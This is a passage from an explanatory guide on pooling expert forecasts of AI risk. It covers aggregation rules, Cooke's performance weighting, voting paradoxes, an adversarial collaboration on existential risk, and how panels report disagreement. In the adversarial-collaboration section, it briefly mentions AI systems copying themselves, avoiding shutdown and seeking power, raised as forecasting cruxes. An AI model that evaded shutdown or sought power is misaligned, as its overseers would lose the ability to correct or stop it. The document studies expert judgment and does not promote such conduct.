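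### Extremizing in the wrong direction

The argument for extremizing is that a plain average wastes information. If ten people each have a different reason to think that an event is 70% likely, the ten reasons together should justify more than 70%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of differing forecasts does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' pooled information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) adds that when some forecasters know more than others, moving the average slightly towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

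Those results transfer poorly to rare AI risks. Satopää and Ungar describe extremizing as moving away from the marginal mean, which is roughly the base rate. The common formula moves away from 50% instead. In the regulator's example, suppose the base rate is 0.1%, with log odds of −6.91. The experts' pooled log odds of −3.60 are well above that, so their evidence points towards danger, and extremizing should raise the estimate:

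−6.91 + 1.5 × (−3.60 + 6.91) = −1.95, or 12.5%

So the same five answers and factor give 12.5% or 0.45%, depending on the starting point. Nobody knows the base rate for an unprecedented harm, so a panel that extremizes has to guess it. Experts also tend to be overconfident, and extremizing makes the resulting errors worse.

Pooling can also erase a well-founded warning. The expert who said 40% may have investigated an attack that the other four have never heard of. The median doesn't depend on how high that answer is, the geometric mean gives it little influence, and extremizing the pooled estimate away from 50% reduces it to about a sixth. Organisers should ask for the expert's reasons before pooling, and sometimes they shouldn't pool at all.

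### Why no rule has every desirable property

Suppose two experts estimate the chances of three outcomes next year: no serious AI incident, an incident caused by misuse, and one caused by a malfunction. One expert gives 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives 75%, 5% and 20%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses these numbers to illustrate the geometric mean. As ratios they are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4, and their geometric mean is 15:3:2, so the pooled chance of an incident is 25%. If the organisers had asked only about "any incident", the experts would have said 40% and 25%, and the pooled chance would have been 32%. A company could therefore make its risk look smaller just by splitting it into more categories.

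The arithmetic mean is 32.5% whether the outcomes are merged before or after pooling, a property statisticians call marginalization. The median lacks this property too, and the medians of several outcomes may not add up to 100%.

The mean fails a different test, because its result depends on whether the organisers average the experts' answers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts say 10% and 40%, and then a new report multiplies the odds of the event by four. If the organisers average first and then update, 25% becomes 57.1%. If the experts update first, they say 30.8% and 72.7%, which average 51.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 52.1% in either order. A rule that gives the same result in either order is called externally Bayesian.

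When there are at least three outcomes, no acceptable rule both satisfies marginalization and is externally Bayesian. A rule that satisfies marginalization and keeps any probability on which all the experts agree must be a weighted average. A weighted average is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight, which defeats the purpose of a panel. Organisers who use the geometric mean should therefore fix the outcome categories before anyone answers. Those who use a weighted average should ask the experts for new estimates when important evidence arrives, instead of adjusting the old average.

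### Pooling ranges and whole distributions

Many questions ask for a quantity, which experts can estimate as a range. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that ransomware will disrupt 2 to 4 hospitals next year, and another is 90% sure that it will disrupt 20 to 22. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 11 to 13, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give to each number of hospitals instead produces a distribution with one peak around 3 and another around 21. Its 90% range, roughly 2 to 22, is much less precise, but the distribution shows what the panel believes.

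Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is common because it is easy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports how this method performed in 33 professional studies on questions whose answers later became known. In 18 of the studies, the combined ranges missed the truth so often that a standard test rejected them as inaccurate at the 5% level.

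Even organisers who want only a single number should ask for ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts and found that taking the median of their averaged distributions improved forecasts by 46% compared with combining their best guesses. One reason may be that a few best guesses are wildly wrong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that these errors are so extreme that averaging more guesses may not bring the result closer to the truth.

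When a panel splits a risk into factors, averaging the experts' estimates of each factor separately can also distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attacks with a 1% chance. Both expect one successful attack, but averaging each factor gives 55 attacks with a 5.5% chance, or about three successful attacks. If every expert has estimated every factor, the organisers can avoid this by multiplying each expert's estimates together before averaging across experts.

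When a police analyst estimates one factor and an economist another, the organisers have to pool the estimates for each factor separately. The cyber studies by Murray and colleagues did this for probabilities by fitting Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to the experts' estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these curves and multiplied them through the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would take a lot of work to stop treating the factors as independent, since a model with ten factors has 45 pairwise correlations to estimate.

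### Cooke's classical model

All the rules so far can give every expert the same weight. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published a method called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives three values that, in the expert's view, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

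These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Suppose Cara and Dan each answer ten seed questions:

| Interval | Expected | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
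| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The first step is to measure how far the counts are from the expected ones, adding up the four intervals (an empty interval adds nothing):

*T* = 2 × sum of [count × ln(count / expected count)]

Cara: 2 × [5 ln(5/4.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + 1 ln(1/0.5)] = 1.50

Dan: 2 × [3 ln(3/0.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 3 ln(3/0.5)] = 15.01

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this high by chance. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 0.68 for Cara and 0.002 for Dan. This distribution is only an approximation with ten questions, but Dan's 90% ranges missed six of the ten answers, so he is clearly overconfident.

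A calibration score alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges. The information score therefore measures how narrow the ranges are. The organisers set a background range for each question, wide enough to include every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of that range that an interval covers and *p* is the interval's probability (5% or 45%):

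information = sum of [*p* × ln(*p* / *r*)], averaged over the seed questions

Suppose the background range is always 0 to 100. Dan always answers 40, 50 and 60, so his intervals cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the range, and his information score is 1.15. Cara always answers 20, 50 and 80 and scores 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information. This product is 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.156 for Cara and 0.002 × 1.15 = 0.0023 for Dan, so Cara gets about 99% of the weight even though Dan's answers are five times as informative. The model also gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, which is set at the value that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

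In real panels, a few experts often get most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions before estimating patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Performance weighting gave two surgical residents 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the pooled risks ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. Calleo (2026) reanalysed 45 older studies in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and 75% of the 453 experts in those studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

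### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

It would be no surprise if the weights worked well on the seed questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights also work on other questions, and whether the scoring encourages experts to answer honestly.

Clemen tested the first point by removing one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that this test is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly, and the test then uses that higher weight to predict the answer. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights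 won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gave the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The probability of at least 20 is 0.005, and even that is too low, because the two comparisons from each study used the same experts and so were not independent.

Later tests gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40, though some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from the published ones. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the seed questions, and the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions overlap heavily, so their number is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

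Colson and Cooke's own test used the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and predicted the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 studies, but that score multiplies calibration by information, and the advantage came from information. The performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative, while their calibration score was about 75% of the one for equal weights. A regulator watching for catastrophes should be more reluctant to accept worse calibration for narrower ranges than a business planning its stock might be, because an overly narrow range can leave out the worst outcomes.

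Equal weights are also hard to beat in other fields. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) reports this for the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, where correlations between forecasters were around 0.995, so weights could improve little. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) treats equal weighting as a demanding benchmark for inflation forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths, *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that the effect of performance weights depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. With one method, the weights improved combinations of computer models and worsened combinations of human forecasts. With another, they did the reverse.

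Another objection is that ten seed questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Differences between experts are usually much larger, and so easier to detect. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. However, each score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and these probabilities exaggerate differences in skill. Cara's score is more than 300 times Dan's after only ten questions. Ten questions may be enough to identify a very overconfident expert, but not to decide which of two good experts deserves more weight.

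Clemen's question about honesty is harder to answer. If all ten true answers had fallen within Cara's 90% ranges, five in each middle interval, her calibration score would have been 0.55. She got 0.68 because she missed one. An expert who understands the formula could therefore gain by giving one deliberately absurd range. Cooke replied that rewarding each honest answer and producing a well-calibrated panel are different goals. He imagined two people forecasting rain on 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. When the other gives a forecast above 50%, it always rains, and when the forecast is below 50%, it never does. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but scores better (0.835 against 0.665) under a standard rule that rewards honest answers. Cooke is right that the goals differ, but most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster.

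### Seed questions for lawyers, economists and doctors

The ideal seed question has an answer that nobody knows yet but that will soon be known, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the classical model for foodborne disease. General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute because experts' scores on them don't predict how well they do in their own field.

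Economists' seed questions are the easiest to write. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones. Economists on a panel about AI and jobs could estimate how much employment of young workers in exposed occupations will change in the next payroll release. Doctors could estimate what share of 500 flagged conversations a second group of clinicians will judge to show suicidal intent, or predict the result of a chatbot trial that is about to report. Lawyers could estimate how many AI-related lawsuits federal courts will receive next quarter, or what percentage of motions to exclude expert witnesses will succeed.

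Seed questions can be very different from the real task. A lawyer who is good at estimating the number of lawsuits, for example, may be poor at judging whether a court would uphold an unprecedented order to withdraw a model. Seed questions usefully test whether experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty in a familiar area, but experts' records on AI itself need separate checking.

The answers to seed questions can also share a cause. If all ten economic questions are about employment in different occupations, one unexpected recession could make a well-calibrated economist miss most of them. Calleo estimated that in three studies on political violence, conflict, and oil and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. If the seeds in all 45 older studies were counted as half as many independent questions, the share of experts with scores below 0.05 would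 fall from 75% to 52.5%. Correcting for shared causes makes the scores fairer, but in Calleo's simulations it did not improve the panel's forecasts. The organisers should mix topics, places and dates so that no single surprise affects most of the seeds.

Experts' scores are also hard to compare across disciplines. If everyone answers the same medical questions, the economists will look incompetent. If each field gets its own questions, a lawyer may outscore a doctor only because the legal questions were easier. Scores are therefore only fair for comparing experts within the same field. A reasonable compromise is to weight experts by performance within their field and decide beforehand how much weight each field gets on each question. For example, lawyers should get no weight on the probability of self-harm.

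### When majority votes contradict each other

Some panels vote on findings instead of estimating probabilities. Suppose a panel must restrict an AI model if two things are true: the model greatly helps criminals, and the company's safeguards won't stop them. Its three members vote as follows:

| | The model greatly helps criminals | Safeguards won't stop them | Restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
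| Security specialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's findings are inconsistent even though each member's opinions are consistent. A majority accepts each of the two premises that together require a restriction, but a majority also rejects the restriction. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent findings on connected questions like these if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way.

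The panel has to give up one of these conditions. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which here leads to a restriction, or it can vote only on the conclusion, which leads to no restriction. Voting on the premises provides reasons that a court or the company can examine. But it can produce a result that two of three members oppose, and it gives the economist an incentive to deny that the model helps criminals just to prevent a restriction.

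Voting on premises also restricts more dangerous models than voting on the conclusion, but it restricts more safe ones too. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all judgments are independent. If both premises are true, a restriction is correct, and voting on premises leads to one 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, voting on premises leads to an unnecessary restriction 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion.

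A panel on AI risk should usually vote on premises, because different members know about different premises. The security specialist can judge how much the model helps criminals, and the lawyer can judge whether the company's contracts and powers let it cut them off. Asking for probabilities instead of votes would show how close each judgment was, but the result would still depend on whether the panel pooled or multiplied them first, as it did for the two experts who both expected one successful attack.

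### Choosing a rule before seeing the answers

Someone who has seen the five answers and wants the safeguard will find good arguments for the mean, and an opponent will find good arguments for the median. The organisers should therefore write down the main rule, the threshold and the alternatives before the first answer arrives. Touzet and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators compare risk estimates with thresholds they have set beforehand. What the organisers already know about the panel should determine the main rule:

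| What the organisers know beforehand | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Experts will assume different scenarios, or nobody knows whose view of the problem is right | Mean, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities if known |
| Experts will share their evidence about a single situation | Geometric mean of odds, without extremizing |
| Experts hold separate evidence, and the base rate and a suitable factor are known from similar questions | Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from the base rate |
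| Careless or strategic answers are the main worry | Median |

For quantities, the organisers should by default average the experts' distributions with equal weights. If each field has at least ten relevant seed questions, they can add a performance-weighted result. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* and the hip fracture study both calculated results with equal weights and with performance weights.

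Jackson and colleagues note that setting or enforcing risk thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Using them here could count the same caution twice, because the regulator's 5% threshold is already low to account for damage that would cost 20 times as much as the safeguard. If the regulator wants an extra safety margin, it should lower the threshold openly and leave the probability as the panel's best estimate.

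The organisers should then publish the result under every rule they listed, together with the anonymous individual answers, so that anyone can try another rule. The choice of rule doesn't matter if all the results are on the same side of the threshold, but in the regulator's case they are not. If the organisers had chosen the mean in advance, they would report 10.6%, add that the median and the geometric mean are below 3%, and explain that the difference comes mainly from one expert's answer of 40%. The regulator could then ask that expert what the other four have missed before deciding whether to require a $50 million safeguard.

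## Reporting disagreement that averaging would hide

A panel of ten experts who all put a risk at 10% has the same average as a panel in which nine say 1% and one says 91%. A regulator should treat these panels very differently, because in the second either one expert is badly wrong or the other nine have missed something. Publishing everyone's answers shows readers the gap, but they also need to know why the experts disagree in order to decide what to do about it.

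### Four reasons why experts disagree

Experts may understand a question differently, have seen different evidence, hold different models of how the world works, or have different values. Organisers can test for each of these:

| What differs | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings | Describe several specific cases and ask whether each would count | Rewrite the question and ask it again |
| Evidence | Give everyone the same documents, then ask for new estimates | Share the evidence or, if it is secret, report who has seen it |
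| Models of the world | Ask what each expert expects in the same scenario, and what would change their mind | Report a result for each model and look for events that the models predict differently |
| Values | Ask everyone to assume the same facts, then ask what should be done | Report the options and the values behind them, and let the decision-maker choose |

Organisers should first check that experts understood the question in the same way, because people answering different questions can seem to disagree when they don't. One of the 24 risks in the 272-expert Delphi study was that AI systems might suffer harm. The severity scale had no category for this, so experts were told to adapt its column on human rights. When they rated who was responsible for this risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their charts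 and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

Disagreement caused by differences in evidence should shrink when people share what they know. A security specialist who has read confidential incident reports might say 10%, while an academic who hasn't says 1%. The organisers could let the academic read the reports, and a new estimate of 9% would show that differences in evidence caused almost all of the gap. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their current estimates are common knowledge, but *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. If experts still disagree after sharing all their evidence, they probably have different models.

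Experts from different fields may never see each other's evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found that technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines of any group in AI safety and ethics, and that the "messiness" of data about people deterred some researchers from collecting it. A computer scientist and a psychologist could therefore disagree about chatbots only because neither has read the other's studies.

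Saeri and colleagues consider their panel's disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks largely empirical, since better data could show who is exposed. They consider disagreement about who is responsible largely normative. For example, experts might disagree about whether the suppliers of computing power should answer for harm that arises when several AI systems interact. The answer depends on how much blame belongs to distant causes, which data can't settle.

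But the study's definition of responsibility also included whether an actor can address the risk and how much it contributes to the harm, which are factual matters. An expert who gave a cloud company a low rating may have thought that it had no duty to act, or that it couldn't do anything useful. An engineer might be able to correct the second belief. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the parts of the definition separately, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was about values.

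### What eight weeks of argument changed

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes one about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

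The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

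The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments may not have caused that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities for a wider range of terrible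 outcomes over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

These answers suggest the groups had different models of how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

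Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how to interpret it. One pointed out that anybody who predicts a break with history has to explain why, which takes a longer argument than saying that something has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests the argument is weak. The second point is a fair reason for caution, but the superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-term questions.

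The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

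This effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. Rational people can't expect new evidence to make them more worried on average, because if they did, they should already be more worried. So if both sides assign the same probability to a finding, learning whether it is true can't narrow the gap between them on average. A crux is useful only if they disagree about its probability.

Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that testers will make a dangerous finding at 60%. The expert would move to 35% if testers made the finding and to 10% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the finding at 10%, and would move to 5.5% with the finding or 0.5% without it. The gap between their risk estimates is now 24 points. It would shrink to 9.5 points without the finding but grow to 29.5 with it, because the concerned expert's estimate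 would rise more than the sceptic's.

The groups' other cruxes had little in common. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects were a weak crux for both, so better employment data would probably do little to settle their disagreement about extinction.

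The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often such projects succeed. The forecasts also date from when GPT-4 was new. But partial or unclear changes of mind are common in other adversarial collaborations too. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

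### The range of defensible views

Discussion often leaves experts divided, so a panel needs a way to report the remaining disagreement. In the 1990s, earthquake specialists developed a method for this in response to the two conflicting American hazard studies of the 1980s. The method is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), it aims to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

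There are four levels of study, which increase in cost and complexity. A level 3 study has these main steps:

1. A small team of experts collects the relevant data, models and methods, and holds a workshop to find gaps.
2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against questions.
3. The team builds a combined model, giving each defensible view a weight and explaining why.
4. At a third workshop, the team defends its preliminary model before a review panel that has followed the whole project.
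5. The team finishes its calculations and documents them, and the panel confirms in writing that it considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

The team's task is to represent the views the evidence can support, including views its members don't hold. Suppose three defensible models put the yearly probability of a serious AI-assisted attack at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and the team gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. The weighted mean is 1.44%, but the report would include all three models with their weights. A regulator could then see that the team gives a one-in-five chance to the model that implies a 5% risk.

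The guidelines tell teams to remove views they consider indefensible instead of giving them a token weight. In this example, giving 1% of the weight to a baseless model with an estimate of 50% would raise the mean by a third, to 1.93%. But the guidelines also warn that ranges are often too narrow, partly because experts are overconfident and partly because they may consider only published models.

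The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that no calculation can prove a team has found the right range, so confidence in the result depends on the process and the review panel. This is a bigger weakness for AI than for earthquakes, because seismologists have much more agreed physics and many more past events to draw on. A team of sceptics from the adversarial collaboration might have excluded the 20% estimate as indefensible, and a team of concerned experts might have excluded the 0.12% estimate. An AI panel that uses this method should therefore include reviewers from both camps and publish the reasons for every exclusion.

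### Confidence, likelihood and the missing tail

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases to express uncertainty. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on the evidence for it and how far experts agree. They describe the probability of an outcome separately, with likelihood terms such as these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
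| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Reporting likelihood and confidence separately is useful for AI risks. "A major AI-assisted blackout is unlikely next year (high confidence)" could describe a risk that many good studies have examined. The same sentence with "low confidence" would mean that the estimate could easily change. A government might accept the well-studied risk but fund more research on the poorly understood one.

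However, the phrases can hide large disagreements. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final estimates were 20% and 0.12%, and both count as "unlikely". An AI panel should therefore print the numbers beside the words.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued more broadly in *Science* in 2007 that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus drew attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. The IPCC's report that year projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists couldn't yet model well. The report stated this exclusion, but anyone who saw only the range could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

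The IPCC adds to this problem by usually giving a likelihood only when its confidence is high, so the most poorly understood dangers may get no number. In 2021 it handled sea level better by giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. AI panels need such statements too, since Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm, even though typical severity scores were close together.

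### Minority statements

Panel members who can't accept the majority's wording can write their own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in 2025 that the UN's AI panel publish notes of dissent. It also proposed that an advisory council be able to change the wording of the panel's report by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. The council could use that power to soften a finding on which all the scientists agreed, so the scientists should also be able to dissent from the council's changes.

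A minority statement is most useful if it gives the number of dissenters, their estimate, their reasons and what would change their minds. For example, two of ten members might write that they put the risk above 10% because they expect criminals to remove a model's safeguards, and that they would lower their estimate if skilled testers failed to remove them within six months. Without the number of dissenters, readers may think the panel was evenly split. The organisers can also check the statement against later evidence.

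### How the International AI Safety Report handles disputes

The *International AI Safety Report* combines a single authoritative text with a right to dissent. The UK government commissioned the report and took inspiration for its principles from bodies such as the IPCC. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair tries to get the advisory panel to agree and makes the final decision if the panel can't. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, which also covers the second report, keeps the option of noting dissenting views.

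Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published that second report in February. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel, senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a combined draft. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a finding, but the report depends heavily on the judgment of the chair and the writers.

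More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated the advisory panel. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* has 31 people on it. Most are officials or employees of public bodies, and one is the chief technology officer of Sony. Judging by their job titles, two work in law and none in economics or medicine. The United States had a nominee on that list but isn't among the countries named in the 2026 report. The senior advisers are more varied and include the economist Daron Acemoglu. Two other economists, David Autor and Anton Korinek, were informal reviewers.

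The rules require the writers to explain where experts disagree and why. On jobs, the executive summary states that "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts", with some expecting new jobs to offset the losses and others thinking automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. This is fair to both sides, but it doesn't give the number of economists on each side or the assumptions that divide them. A survey with a variance decomposition could have supplied much of this, but the one by Karger and colleagues closed after the report's December 2025 cut-off for evidence.

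The summary's wording on cyberattacks is even less informative. It describes it as "uncertain" whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. That could mean that every expert is unsure, or that half are sure attackers will benefit more and half are sure defenders will. If every expert is unsure, a government could reasonably wait for more data, but if the experts are confident and divided, it should first find out why.

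The report's breadth has also drawn criticism. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticized the first edition for focusing on technical fixes and not explaining how its writers had chosen which risks to include. Dobbe attributed the narrow framing of AI safety to the dominance of computer science and software engineering, and argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and laws. A medical chatbot could answer every question correctly and still be unsafe if a hospital used it to replace the nurses who notice when a patient is getting worse.

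Bengio and colleagues came closest to replying when they explained the scope of the 2026 edition. They narrowed it to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, where they thought scientific understanding was weakest, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They wanted to complement bodies that study broader effects, such as the UN panel. They also listed Dobbe among the informal reviewers and covered ways to make society more resilient.

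This addresses the complaint about unexplained choices better than the complaint about disciplines. Leaving broader harms to the UN panel won't necessarily bring in more social scientists, because most of the panel's members are technical or natural scientists. The report's contributor lists also mostly give employers rather than fields, so readers can't easily check how many disciplines were involved. Adding each person's field would be a simple improvement.

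### Deciding while experts still disagree

Disagreement among experts matters to a decision only if their answers fall on different sides of the decision's threshold. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both risks were far too high.

Now suppose a restriction on an AI model would cost 10 (in millions of dollars, for example) and prevent a harm of 1,000. It breaks even if the probability of the harm is 1% (10 / 1,000). One group of experts says 0.1% and another says 5%, so they disagree about whether the restriction is worthwhile:

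| | If 0.1% is right | If 5% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restricting | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm without a restriction | 1 | 50 |
| Loss from choosing wrongly | 9 (restricting) | 40 (not restricting) |

To compare expected values, the regulator has to decide how likely each group is to be right. With equal weights, the probability of harm is 2.55% and the expected harm is 25.5, so the restriction is worthwhile. It stays worthwhile as long as the more worried group has more than about an 18% chance of being right (9 / 49). But the geometric mean of the two groups' odds gives a probability of only 0.72%, and at that probability the restriction would not be worthwhile. Reporting the 18% threshold is more useful than reporting either average, because the regulator can then judge whether the more worried group is that likely to be right.

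The weights in an expected-value calculation may be little more than guesses, because neither group has a record of predicting such harms. A small change in the weights near 18% would reverse the decision. The calculation also assumes that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10, which many people would reject if the loss were irreversible.

Minimax regret does not need weights. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The maximum regret is 9 for restricting the model and 40 for doing nothing, so the rule selects the restriction. If the regulator could restrict the model for only some users, with costs and benefits in proportion, the rule would select restricting it for about 82% of users. The regret would then be about 7.3 whichever group was right.

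The rule's main drawback is that it ignores how credible each view is. The 5% estimate would count just as much if it came from one person with no evidence, so the organisers would first have to remove indefensible views, as a SSHAC team does. Regret must also be calculated from the experts' probabilities, not from what eventually happens. Otherwise the regret would be 990 if the regulator did nothing and the harm occurred, compared with 10 for an unnecessary restriction. The rule would then support restricting the model even if everyone agreed that the chance of harm was one in a million.

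Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the regulator could also promote the model, with a net gain of 40 if the 0.1% estimate is right and a net loss of 100 if the 5% estimate is right. The maximum regret is now 50 for restricting, 41 for doing nothing and 90 for promoting. The rule now favors doing nothing over restricting, although neither option has become better or worse. A company could exploit this by proposing an attractive but reckless alternative.

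In the original example, both methods favour the restriction unless the regulator gives the worried group less than an 18% chance of being right. If the methods conflict, a study to find out which group is right may be worth funding. With equal weights, restricting immediately means a loss of 10. If the regulator could learn the answer first, it would restrict only if the 5% estimate was right, and the expected loss would fall to 5.5. A conclusive study would therefore be worth up to 4.5, provided the harm couldn't happen while the regulator waited for the results.

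## Checking which experts turn out to be right

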